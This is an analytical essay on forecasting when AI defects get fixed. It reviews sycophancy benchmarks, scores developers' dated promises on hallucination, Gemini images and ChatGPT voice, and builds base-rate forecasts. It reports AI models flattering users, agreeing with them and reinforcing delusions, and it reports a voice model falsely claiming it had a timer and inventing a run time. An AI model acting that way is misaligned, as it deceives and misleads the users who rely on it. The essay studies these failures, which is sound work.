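Conlon and Schwardmann have the longest series of measurements. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model got the same test, so changes in the test can't explain the trend. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Among models released since 2024, sycophancy fell by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Their separate ratings of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either.

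We can infer little from this slope about when models will stop favoring the user's leaning. Each decision appeared with both leanings, so a model that ignored the user's leaning would average 50% supporting arguments. If a typical model starts at 62%, as the chatbot in the experiment did, a fall of 0.24 points a year would take 50 years to close the gap. The reported p-value of 0.766 implies a 95% range from a fall of about 1.8 points a year to a rise of about 1.4. At the fastest fall in that range, the gap would close in between six and seven years, and with a rise it would never close.

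This trend covers many companies, so one developer could be doing much better. It also covers only the first reply to a question about a decision, so we can't use it to predict when models will stop giving in to a persistent user.

| Measurements | Kind of sycophancy | Length of series | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | One-sided arguments, flattery and agreement | 102 models | No significant trend since 2024 |
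| Keough | Seven kinds of prompt, including requests for praise | Three Gemini generations | Worse, then better |
| Anthropic, reported by Ye and colleagues | Advice about relationships | Before and after a change in training | Roughly halved |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Flattery and reinforcing delusions | Two ChatGPT models | Lower in GPT-5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing the user's actions | One set of models | Unknown |
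| Tang and colleagues | Giving in to long pressure | One set of models | Unknown |
| Huang and Zhang | Changing an answer after one objection | One set of models | Unknown |

Keough's series shows that extrapolating from a few scores is risky. Averaged over tests with and without extra instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.71 and Gemini 3.0 Flash 1.53, so the last model was slightly worse than the first. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two scores would have predicted that the problem would keep getting worse, while one who used only the last two would have predicted a perfect score of 1 after about three more generations.

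Even two measurements made under the same model name may not be comparable. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues repeated an August 2025 test of GPT-5 that used OpenAI's *API*, the connection through which other programs use a model. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In October, under the same name, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the reversal. OpenAI's October update for people in distress may have caused it, but outsiders can't confirm this.

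GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 showed slightly less through the API. A forecast about ChatGPT should therefore use tests of ChatGPT itself, although these are slower because someone may have to copy each message by hand.

Researchers could turn the one-off tests into useful series by repeating them on each new release, but they would have to keep the simulated user the same. When Tang and colleagues used a weaker model as the simulated user, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate on factual questions fell from 92% to 75%. Someone who didn't notice the substitution would mistake that drop for an improvement in DeepSeek.

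## How accurate have developers' public estimates been?

Developers test their next models months before anyone else can use them, so they may know that a defect is nearly fixed before outsiders can measure any improvement. Several have publicly given dates for fixes, and six of the dates below have passed. One of those six estimates came true on time if the speakers' words are read strictly, and three did if they are read leniently. The clearest success was an estimate for a rollback, and nobody who predicted when confabulation would end was clearly right.

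### Who gave a date

The best-known estimate came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a visit to Delhi in June 2023. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, asked him what could be done about hallucination. O'Brien (2023) quotes his answer in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …*. Altman thought OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and added that by then "we won't still talk about these".

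| Speaker | Role | Date | Defect | Words | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Developer | June 2023 | Confabulation | "a year and a half, two years" | December 2024 to June 2025 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI | Developer | June 2023 | Confabulation | "largely eliminated by 2025" | January to December 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Developer | February 2024 | Gemini's faulty images of people | "couple of weeks, few weeks" | March 2024 |
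| OpenAI | Developer | June 2024 | New voice mode not good enough to launch | "one more month" | Late July 2024 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Developer | April 2025 | Sycophancy in the latest GPT-4o | "some today and some this week" | May 3, 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Developer | April 2026 | Voice mode can't time a run | "Maybe another year" | April 2027 |
| Raza Habib, Humanloop | Outside founder | April 2024 | Confabulation | "Within a year" | April 2025 |
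| Emily Bender, University of Washington | Critic | August 2023 | Confabulation | "This isn't fixable" | Never |

Other people in the industry were more careful. O'Brien also quotes Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who said there would always be "some rate" at which a model predicts the next word inaccurately. Shane Orlick, who ran the AI writing company Jasper, didn't know whether the problem would ever be completely solved but expected steady improvement. Bill Gates thought models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time". These statements have held up well, but none includes a date.

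### What counts as "a much, much better place"?

Altman's answer comes out right or wrong depending on which part of it we score.

On a lenient reading, Altman predicted that ChatGPT would make things up much less often than it did in June 2023. This was probably true by June 2025, at least for free users. In 2023 they had GPT-3.5, which invented references about three times as often as GPT-4, and by 2025 they had GPT-4o, which is newer than both. The improvement is harder to show for subscribers who already had GPT-4 when Altman spoke.

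Read strictly, Altman's remark that people would have stopped talking about the problem was wrong. In April 2025, near the end of the two years, OpenAI released o3, which still gave false answers to nearly half of the questions on SimpleQA. That September, three months after the later deadline, OpenAI itself published an explanation of why language models hallucinate. By December 2026, after 42 months, or 1.75 times the two years Altman allowed, researchers were still building new tests of hallucination.

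An intermediate reading is that OpenAI reached the "much, much better place" with GPT-5 in August 2025, after 26 months instead of 24. GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on open-ended factual prompts. But Altman was talking about the ChatGPT of 2023, and nobody seems to have run the same test on that version and GPT-5.

Suleyman, then head of the chatbot company Inflection AI, made a stronger claim, though "by 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended. The strict verdict is a miss even on the later reading, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions on AA-Omniscience in November 2025. On the easier task of summarising a supplied document, however, one Google model already had an error rate below 1%. Judged only on summaries, Suleyman could be called right, so the lenient verdict is unclear and depends on what people were asking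 their chatbots to do.

Habib had the best argument of the three. He co-founded Humanloop, a London company that made tools for working with language models. In *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024), Habib pointed out that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before developers train them on human preferences, meaning their confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether it is right. Preference training then undoes this, so the knowledge is already in the model and developers only have to find out how to preserve it.

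The calibration charts for GPT-4 that Kalai and colleagues later reproduced support the first part of this argument. The date doesn't follow from it, though, because we can know what training has damaged without knowing how long it will take to find training that avoids the damage. OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on April 16, 2025, exactly a year after Habib spoke, and o4-mini gave false answers to 75% of the SimpleQA questions.

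The headline of Royle's article uses "solvable" rather than "solved", which suggests a more generous test of whether, within a year, some developer would show how to make a capable model decline most of the questions it can't answer. Gemini 4 Argon arguably did this in September 2026, with a 15% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. By that standard, what Habib predicted would take a year took about 29 months.

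### The scores

The table compares these estimates by dividing the time each fix took by the time the speaker predicted, so a ratio of 2 means the fix took twice as long as predicted. Where the speaker gave a range, the table uses the later date, and it counts "few weeks" as four weeks. If the defect is still there, the ratio is a minimum and will rise until the defect is fixed.

| Estimate | Lenient verdict | Strict verdict | Actual time ÷ predicted time, strict reading | How sure is the verdict? |
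|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on confabulation | Right | Wrong | More than 1.7 | Fairly sure if lenient, very sure if strict |
| Suleyman on confabulation | Unclear | Wrong | More than 1.3 | Sure only if strict |
| Habib on confabulation | Wrong | Wrong | More than 2.6 | Sure |
| Hassabis on Gemini's images | Wrong | Wrong | 6.6 | Very sure |
| OpenAI on launching voice mode | Right | Slightly late | 1.2 | Very sure |
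| Altman on the GPT-4o update | Right | Right | 0.3 | Very sure about the rollback |
| Altman on the voice timer | Open | Open | 0.7 so far | No verdict yet |

Averaging the ratios would be wrong, because three are minimums for defects that remain and a fourth belongs to an estimate that isn't due yet. The Kaplan-Meier estimator can handle this by treating an unfulfilled estimate like an open bug. But the median it gives, 6.6, is just the ratio for Gemini's images, the only case that lasted long enough to be counted at that point. Seven cases are too few to estimate a typical delay.

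### Three repairs with a clear end

Altman's statement about GPT-4o is the easiest to score. On Sunday, April 27, 2025, two days after the release, he promised fixes within the week. The main one, the rollback, was complete on Tuesday.

This estimate was easy to get right because OpenAI had been running the better version until a few days earlier, so the fix required no new discoveries.

The rollback also did less than it may have seemed to. Altman blamed "the last couple" of updates, but OpenAI undid only one, and the sycophancy was older than either. VentureBeat reports that a version of GPT-4o from late 2024 already had some of the highest rates of social sycophancy among the models tested with the ELEPHANT benchmark. OpenAI set itself a deadline for the quick repair but not for the more difficult retraining meant to deal with the cause, which had to wait for GPT-5.

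Google expected to restore Gemini's ability to draw people within weeks, but the repair proved difficult and took about six months. In February 2024 the chatbot was producing absurd pictures of historical figures, such as ethnically diverse German soldiers from 1943, so Google stopped it from drawing people. On February 26 Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an audience in Barcelona that the feature should be back in a couple of weeks or a few weeks. Google announced its return on August 28, at first only for paying users and in English.

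The feature took 26 weeks to return, which is 6.6 times as long as Hassabis predicted if "few weeks" means four, and 13 times as long if we take his estimate as two. It came back with a new image model, Imagen 3. Two weeks would have been a reasonable guess for rewriting an instruction, and six months is about what we would expect if Google had to wait for a new model. Hassabis may have misjudged the kind of repair needed more than how fast Google could work.

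Launching OpenAI's new voice mode wasn't strictly a repair, but the company was also estimating how long it would need to make a model good enough. OpenAI showed the voice mode in May 2024 and planned to give it to a small group of subscribers in June. Landymore reported in *Pipe Dreams* that the company then asked for another month "to reach our bar to launch". The first subscribers got it on July 30, about five weeks after OpenAI announced the delay.

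Measured from May, the test took about 11 weeks instead of seven, a ratio of 1.6. Measured from the revised estimate, the ratio was 1.2. The revised estimate was more accurate, as should be expected of one made closer to the end of the work. OpenAI also expected to reach all its Plus subscribers in the fall. It began to do so in late September, and by early October users on the company's forum were comparing the new mode's glitches in a thread called *Advanced Voice Mode Limited*.

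### The voice that couldn't time a run

The only estimate whose deadline has not yet passed concerns the same voice mode. A TikTok user called Husk asked ChatGPT to time a one-mile run. The voice model had no timer, so it made up a result. The journalist Laurie Segall showed Altman the video in an interview on April 2 (iHeartMedia, 2026). According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, Altman called it "a known issue" and said, without being asked for a date, that it would be "maybe another year before something like that works well".

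Husk then played the clip to ChatGPT, and the voice model replied that it did have a timer. Husk asked it to time another run and almost immediately claimed to have finished, but it gave a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

The model has two defects, which could be fixed at different times. It can't measure time, which is a missing feature, and it claims that it can, which is confabulation. By mid-2025, a user had already separated the two in *Timer Simulation and Expectation alignment*, a post on OpenAI's forum, arguing that the misleading language is a problem whether or not OpenAI ever adds a timer. An instruction to say "I can't time that" might fix the false claim in a day. Altman's estimate was about the feature, since he promised to "add the intelligence into the voice models".

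A timer is harder to add to ChatGPT's voice mode than it sounds. In April 2026, voice mode waited until the user stopped speaking, processed what it had heard and replied. It did nothing between turns, so no part of the model tracked the time. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) makes the more general point that a timer needs some design beyond language generation.

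OpenAI replaced this design on July 8 with GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or use a tool. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) says this gives the model "a better sense of time". A model that runs continuously could in principle keep track of a run or start a timer in another program, but OpenAI doesn't promise a timer in the announcement.

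Early tests of the new model were not encouraging, but they tested letter counting rather than timing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reports that Husk asked the model how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four. Another user found that it miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Gizmodo mentions the timer video but doesn't report a new attempt at it.

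There is no sign of a fix since then. OpenAI updated the voice model to GPT-Live-1.1 on October 15, and its *ChatGPT release notes* mention more natural accents and new voices, but they list no timer between September 21 and October 30. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, didn't list one in November either. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies don't announce every improvement. The simplest way to find out is to ask the current model to time a run and check its answer with a stopwatch.

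As of December 2026, eight of Altman's 12 months have passed. On December 11, OpenAI will retire the older voice mode that failed Husk's test. That shouldn't count as a fix unless GPT-Live can do what the older model couldn't. A timer that worked only through a connected app would be a workaround, though it might still satisfy Altman's words, because "something like that works well" doesn't specify how.

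The voice mode also shows why a forecast has to name the product. Queen and Zou count miscounting letters among the weaknesses that have expired, but ChatGPT's newest voice model still did it in July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had largely stopped using the previous voice model because it was so out of date. He describes it as a GPT-4o-era model whose knowledge ended in 2024. Fixes could therefore take a year or two longer to reach people who spoke to ChatGPT than people who typed.

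### "This isn't fixable"

Bender, a linguist, made the opposite kind of prediction in O'Brien's article, arguing that the mismatch between the technology and what people want from it is permanent. This is because, in Bender's view, language models are designed to make things up, and when the result is correct, "that is by chance".

Bender's claim that confabulation isn't fixable can be disproved, but it can't be confirmed by any particular date. It still holds if "fixable" means that a model never states a falsehood, because every properly tested model still confabulates. It looks too pessimistic if "fixable" means that the failure can become rare enough for a particular use, because invented references, the standard example of the problem in 2023, are now rare in the best models. Bender's phrase "by chance" has held up less well, because a model that gets 63% of AA-Omniscience's difficult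 questions right, as GPT-6 Astra did, isn't choosing its answers at random.

Kalai and colleagues' theory supports part of each side's position. It implies that errors are inevitable for base models but not for systems that can decline to answer, and it gives no date for a fix.

Bender also predicted, more specifically, that as models improved, the remaining errors would be in obscure cases, where a reader was less likely to notice them. This prediction has been fairly accurate. For example, GPT-4o often gave the wrong DOI for a real work, an error that a reader will find only by following the link. But models still make obvious errors too, such as miscounting the Es in "seventeen".

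Critics have an easier task than developers in one respect, because someone who says "not by 2025" about a difficult problem will usually be right, but that doesn't show they know when it will be solved. Bender and Altman could both be right by different standards, and people giving interviews don't have to agree on a standard first, as they would in a prediction market.

### Do narrow faults meet their dates more often?

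All three estimates for confabulation failed on the strict reading. Three estimates for narrower faults have come due. One fix was early, one was a few days late, and one took more than six times as long as predicted. We would expect this if narrow faults are easier to forecast, but it is very little evidence.

Suppose we count the voice launch as a success, so that two of the six estimates came true. If the type of defect made no difference, the chance that both successes would fall among the three narrow ones is

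(3/6) × (2/5) = 20%

A pattern this strong would therefore appear by chance one time in five. The evidence is weaker than that suggests because the estimates aren't independent. Three of them concern confabulation, and a breakthrough in 2024 would have made all three right, so they are closer to one failure than to three. Altman also made three of the seven dated estimates.

A better reason to trust a developer's date is that the developer already has the fix. OpenAI had the old GPT-4o ready to restore, and in June 2024 it had a working voice mode that needed more testing and adjustment. In 2023, nobody had a model that had stopped confabulating, so Altman and Suleyman were predicting both the discovery of a fix and the work that would follow. Google's problem with images was narrow, but it seems Google didn't yet have the model that would solve it.

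The same distinction applies to faults that never get a public date. While trying GPT-Live before its launch, Willison noticed that it kept interrupting to laugh at remarks that weren't jokes. Willison reported this to OpenAI, which apparently made some adjustments. A developer who can reproduce such a fault and adjust the model the same week could probably have given a good estimate, but Willison says only that the laughing became less likely within a few weeks.

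### What the record leaves out

A list of developers' promises would omit Willison's bug, because OpenAI never said when it would be fixed. People also remember missed promises better than kept ones. Gizmodo ended its report on the timer by remarking that Altman now had a year to fix it, and someone will check in April 2027. Few people check whether a routine fix arrived on the day a company said it would.

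Selective press coverage can make developers' estimates look much less accurate than they were. Suppose developers give 100 dates and meet 70 of them. If journalists later write about half of the 30 failures but only a tenth of the 70 successes, the public record will contain 15 failures and seven successes, and developers will seem to have missed 68% of their dates instead of 30%. We can't correct the table for this because nobody knows the real proportions, but the true record is probably better than it looks.

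Companies can also avoid missing a deadline by not setting one. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, it said it was working to add video and screen sharing "soon". According to its help page, Live still supported neither in November, and OpenAI was about to retire the older mode that did. Because "soon" sets no deadline, the delay can't be counted as a miss. Counting only dated estimates therefore makes a company's record look better than it would if all its promises were included.

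Commercial motives mostly push estimates towards optimism. Altman was on a world tour to promote OpenAI when Bagler asked about recipes, and predicting another decade of hallucination would have reduced subscription sales. He was less optimistic about the product at the time, joking to the same audience that he trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody else on Earth did. Habib's company also stood to gain if businesses believed that models would soon be reliable.

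A developer can also claim success without lowering the failure rate by deciding that the failure isn't a defect. Orlick called hallucinations "an added bonus" for Jasper's customers, who used them as ideas for marketing. Habib thought that models would need to propose "weird and novel" things if they were ever to create new knowledge, and that they could be useful even if confabulation wasn't solved. Both may be right about creative work.

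Developers sometimes have an incentive to overestimate instead. A developer who expects to fix the timer in six months has a good reason to say a year, because finishing early is better publicity than finishing late. A year for a timer is much more cautious than two years for confabulation. Wright (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* that Altman admitted in August 2026 to having been too optimistic about how quickly people would take up AI. He was talking about customers' habits, which he said were harder to change than "the tech nerds realize", so his admission isn't direct evidence about the estimates for defects.

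Inside knowledge should make developers' estimates better than outsiders', and in the timer case we can partly see what the speaker knew. Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the work behind GPT-Live took six months, up to early August, so it must have begun around February, about two months before Altman's interview. Altman probably knew that a new voice system was coming within months and still allowed a year for the timer, which suggests that he didn't expect the new system to solve the problem by itself.

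Outsiders couldn't have known any of this in April. But inside knowledge doesn't seem to have helped much in forecasting confabulation. Altman ran the company that made ChatGPT, while Habib had seen OpenAI's plans only at a private meeting in 2023 with Altman and about 20 software developers and startup heads. Both expected the problem to be over, or nearly over, by the middle of 2025.

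## What does each method forecast for the same defect?

We can compare the methods by giving them all the same question. Suppose someone asked on June 30, 2023 whether OpenAI would release a model within two years that, without web search, invented references at most a fifth as often as GPT-4. A *hindcast* answers such a question using only the evidence available on that date, and we can then check the answer against what happened.

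### Invented references, as seen from June 2023

Walters and Wilder collected their references in April 2023 but published the results in September, too late to help. The best evidence was *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in May. Agrawal and colleagues asked OpenAI's models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics and searched for every title in Bing. GPT-3 invented 73.6% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-4 46.8%. A fifth of GPT-4's rate is about 9.4%.

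The slope of a trend line through these scores depends on which release date we use for GPT-3. The tested version came out in November 2022, three and a half months before GPT-4. On the log-odds scale, a line from that version to GPT-4 reaches 9.4% at the end of September 2023. But the tested version was a late revision of a model from June 2020. If we use that date instead, the line reaches 9.4% in April 2028.

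No growth model could have produced a forecast, because growth models need a record of failures and repairs over time, and outsiders had only three scores, each from a different language model.

Nobody had yet retested a large set of old findings on newer models either, so there was no survival curve to use. A forecaster could still have fallen back on a rule that needs only the defect's age. Suppose a defect is t months old, and we are equally likely to be looking at it at any point in its life. The chance that it will last at least another s months is then

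t/(t + s)

A defect that is t months old will last another s months only if less than t/(t + s) of its life is over. If every fraction is equally likely, the chance of that is t/(t + s). Counted from ChatGPT's launch, the defect was seven months old and had a 7/31, or 23%, chance of lasting another 24 months, so a fix by June 2025 was 77% likely. Counted from GPT-3's launch, it was three years old, and a fix by the same date was only 40% likely.

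Altman and Suleyman both expected the wider problem of confabulation to be mostly over by some time in 2025, and Agrawal and colleagues gave outsiders a reason to believe them. When asked several times who wrote an invented paper, GPT-4 often gave different names, but it often named the right people for real ones. This check rated a real title above an invented one about 88% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a better way of generating answers might reduce the problem without retraining, though they considered their checks too expensive to be practical.

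### What happened to the references

OpenAI probably missed the target. In June 2025, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* asked GPT-4o for literature reviews, using prompts modelled on Walters and Wilder's. GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%. A fivefold improvement on GPT-4's 18% in 2023 would have been 3.6%. The comparison is rough because the topics were different, but even on major depressive disorder, the best-known of the three conditions, GPT-4o invented 6%. On the other two it invented 28% and 29%.

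Other tests of GPT-4o gave much higher rates of nonexistent references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one in which only 40 to 50% of 274,000 references existed.

The answer might have been different if the question had covered any company's chatbot. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) found that Grok and DeepSeek invented no references, although only 60% of Grok's references and 48% of DeepSeek's were completely correct.

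OpenAI's small models improved soon after the deadline, but it is hard to say by how much. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models without search and checked their references against three databases. When Naser required a close match, the share of unverified references fell fourfold, from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini. With a looser match it fell less than twofold, from 16.7% to 9.3%. The looser figures are probably more accurate, because a check of 75 borderline references found that 71 were real. Anthropic's small model got worse by either standard, rising from 48.8% to 56.8% with the close match.

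Queen and Zou found that leading models rarely invented references by September 2026. OpenAI's best models therefore probably reached the target between mid-2025 and September 2026. One trend line's forecast was at least 21 months too early, and the other's was at least 19 months too late.

The result would also have been different if the question had been about the number of invented references instead of the rate. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen without internet access. The newer models cited so much more that the number of invented references per answer rose in every pair, even where the rate did not. They may cite more because developers now train models with search tools, and the models keep citing when the tools are missing.

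An audit reviewed in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026, a roughly tenfold increase. Some of these references may come from fraud rather than from language models.

### Excessive praise, as seen from June 2023

A forecaster in 2023 would have had almost no data on excessive praise. The main data were about agreement. Perez and colleagues had found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues recount. Extending that pattern suggests that sycophancy would get worse as models grew, but praise and agreement don't always change together.

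Better evidence came out in October, a few months too late for the hindcast. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic on four kinds of writing task. Both people and the models trained to imitate their ratings sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. These findings would have given a forecaster good reason to expect the problem to last.

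The defect did last. Two months before the June 2025 deadline, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. In Queen and Zou's retests, models' praise followed the user's preference more closely than in the original study, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in flattery. So the pessimistic guess based on the agreement data was right about praise, though perhaps by luck. A trend would still be hard to fit because, according to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), explicit praise has rarely been measured on its own.

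### What the crowd expected

Nieman Lab reports that Suleyman's prediction led several AI experts to discuss a bet in June 2023 on how long it would take to reduce AI falsehoods. On June 12, a similar question opened on Metaculus, a website where forecasters pool their estimates of the chances of future events and are scored for accuracy. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) covered the same fivefold reduction by the same date, but for hallucination in general, not just references.

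The answer was no. The crowd's last forecast was 10%, but a December 2024 copy of the Metaculus page shows a forecast of 80% with only about six months left.

The crowd's 80% forecast seems to have been part of a lasting error. Metaculus gave the crowd a score of −85.7 over the life of the question, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns zero. A constant forecast of about 72% would have earned the same score. The late fall to 10% was less impressive than it looks, since by then people could see that the deadline was close and no such product had appeared.

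The crowd was too confident about a fivefold improvement, but it made the opposite mistake on a less demanding question. The crowd estimate for *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) was November 16, 2024. The question resolved to May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the estimate was six months too late.

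| Method | Invented references cut to a fifth by June 30, 2025 | Excessive praise fixed by the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Growth model | No forecast | No forecast |
| Age of the defect | 77% or 40%, depending on the starting date | No forecast |
| Benchmark trend | Yes (September 2023) or no (April 2028) | No, if praise follows agreement |
| Developers | Probably yes | No forecast |
| Metaculus crowd | 80% in December 2024, for all hallucination | No forecast |
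| What happened | Probably no | No |

### Two base rates for the next year

A forecaster in December 2026 has more evidence, including the estimate that 60% of documented weaknesses are still visible after 24 months. If the hazard rate is constant, the share that survives any 12 months is √0.6, or about 77%, so the chance of a fix in the next year is about 23%.

The age rule gives almost the same answer for a defect that has lasted three years. The defect's chance of disappearing in the next 12 months is 12/(36 + 12), or 25%.

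It is tempting to treat this as confirmation, but the two calculations agree only because we chose three years.

| Age of the defect | Chance of a fix in 12 months, constant hazard | Chance of a fix in 12 months, age rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23% | 50% |
| 3 years | 23% | 25% |
| 6 years | 23% | 14% |

The methods also contradict each other on whether age matters. With a constant hazard, a defect's age doesn't affect its chance of being fixed, while under the age rule an old defect is likely to last longer than a new one. For a three-year-old defect, the chance of a fix within ten years is 92% with a constant hazard and 77% under the age rule. Neither calculation uses any facts about the particular defect beyond its age, so their agreement isn't evidence of whether it is easy to fix.

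A defect's age is often debatable. Excessive praise is a little over three years old if we count from Sharma and colleagues' paper, and at that age the chance of a fix in the next year is 24%. Confabulation is four years old if we count from ChatGPT's launch, which makes the chance 20%, or six and a half if we count from GPT-3's, which makes it 13%.

The type of defect should then move the forecast up or down, though closely related defects can have very different histories. Leading models now rarely invent references, but they invent software packages about as often as before. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that the best invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, compared with 3.59% for the best model in a 2024 study. A forecast for a third kind of confabulation, such as invented court cases, could therefore differ greatly depending on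 which of these two defects the forecaster used as a guide.

A forecast for sycophancy should be more cautious about models deferring to a claim in the prompt than about models giving way to an objection. Yao and colleagues found the first behavior in every base model they tested.

### A forecast for confabulation

Suppose we forecast in December 2026 whether confabulation will be fixed by December 5, 2027. It counts as fixed if OpenAI's most capable public model, without search, answers at least 45% of the questions on the current version of AA-Omniscience correctly and no more than 1% incorrectly. OpenAI's leading models over the following six months must meet the same standard.

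The criterion includes a minimum for correct answers because refusals can change a ranking completely. Of the five models in the test of invented software packages, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%). It had refused almost a third of the prompts.

If invented references were the criterion, a computer could look them up, but somebody would have to check the flagged ones by hand. Badalova and Mayr tried five checking tools on 104 references. RefChecker, the tool that caught the most bad references, found 32 of 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. If it were equally strict elsewhere, a model that invented nothing would seem to invent about half its references.

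GPT-6 Astra gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions on the original AA-Omniscience, so reaching 1% requires roughly a nineteenfold reduction. Most of the lifetimes of documented weaknesses measure the time to a fivefold reduction. If the rate falls by the same proportion every month, a nineteenfold reduction takes about 1.8 times as long. Adjusting for this raises the half-life from 33 months to 60 and lowers the chance of success within a year from about 23% to 13%.

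The fix also has to last. If OpenAI releases two more leading models in the following six months, and each has a 10% chance of bringing the failure back, the fix has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of lasting. That lowers the forecast to about 10%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than the model before it, and the fitted trend in wrong answers from OpenAI's models doesn't reach 1% until 2029. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon gets only about 2% of questions wrong and 48% right. OpenAI could train a model to abstain in the same way, so 10% still seems reasonable.

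If any company's model could meet the criterion, and only had to do so once, the chance would be much higher, perhaps 50%, because Argon's rate would only have to halve. But Google's more capable Gemini 4 Carbon gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Argon, and at 1% even a few mistakes in the answer key could determine whether a model meets the criterion.

### A forecast for excessive praise

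Measuring excess praise requires a new test because there is no established series of results to extend. Independent readers could rate 200 weak short stories and 200 good ones out of ten. A tester would then submit each story to ChatGPT as their own work and ask for a rating. The excess praise would be ChatGPT's average rating for the weak stories minus the readers' average for the same stories.

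If the readers give the weak stories an average of 4 and ChatGPT gives them 7, the excess is 3 points. Excess praise would count as fixed if the excess in December 2027 were no more than a fifth of the December 2026 figure, or 0.6 points in this example. ChatGPT's ratings for the good stories would also have to stay within 0.6 points of the readers' ratings, so that it couldn't pass by rating every story as mediocre.

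The user states no opinion in this test, so it separates praise from agreement. It also covers exaggerated praise of the user's work, which is the most common kind of excessive praise according to *Sycophantic Praise*. It would miss a chatbot that called the user a genius but rated the story fairly.

The base rate is about 23%, or odds of 0.30 to 1 (0.23/0.77). We can adjust these odds by estimating how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if a fix were coming within a year than if it weren't. Queen and Zou found that praise had come to follow the user's preference more closely. If we judge that result half as likely if a fix is coming within a year as if it isn't, we halve the odds to 0.15 to 1, or a probability of 13%.

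The halving is a judgement, and someone else might reasonably choose a third or two thirds. Applying it several times would be a more serious mistake, because Turner's commentary and the Russian news report describe the same retests. A forecaster who treated all three as separate evidence would halve the odds three times and reach 3.6%.

Keough's experiment can count as separate evidence because it used a different test. A short instruction removed 88% of the excess sycophancy on prompts that demanded praise, more than the 80% reduction this criterion requires. The criterion applies to ChatGPT as people use it, so OpenAI could meet it with a workaround. But Keough tested Gemini, and ChatGPT may need more improvement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, 73.5% of 102 models gave less one-sided advice than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. About 15% seems a fair final forecast.

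Averaging forecasts from different methods requires the same care. The constant-hazard figure and the age rule are two versions of one base rate, so it is better to average them before combining the result with a benchmark trend. A crowd's forecast may also repeat evidence already in the calculation. Metaculus users could read Altman's estimate, so combining the crowd's 80% with Altman's optimism would have counted some of the same information twice.

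### Scoring the forecasts

Once the deadline passes, we can score a probability with the *Brier score*:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the Metaculus question about a fivefold reduction, the crowd's December 2024 forecast of 80% scores 0.8², or 0.64, and its final forecast of 10% scores 0.01. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

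One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad. If events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, one forecast in five will still score 0.64, and the average will be 0.16. In the hindcast for invented references, the age rule would have scored 0.59 or 0.16, depending only on whether the forecaster started counting from ChatGPT or GPT-3.

Finding out which of two careful forecasters is more accurate takes many forecasts. Suppose one gives a 10% chance that excessive praise will be fixed by December 2027 and another gives 15%. If it isn't fixed by then, they score 0.010 and 0.023, and if it is, they score 0.81 and 0.72. The difference is small either way, and one result can't show whose probability was closer to the truth.

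Forecasters can get more results by giving probabilities for several defects, companies and dates, but these results are also correlated. If OpenAI fixes confabulation in 2027 and the fix lasts, forecasts for 2028 and 2029 will also resolve yes, so scoring all three years is closer to one test than to three.
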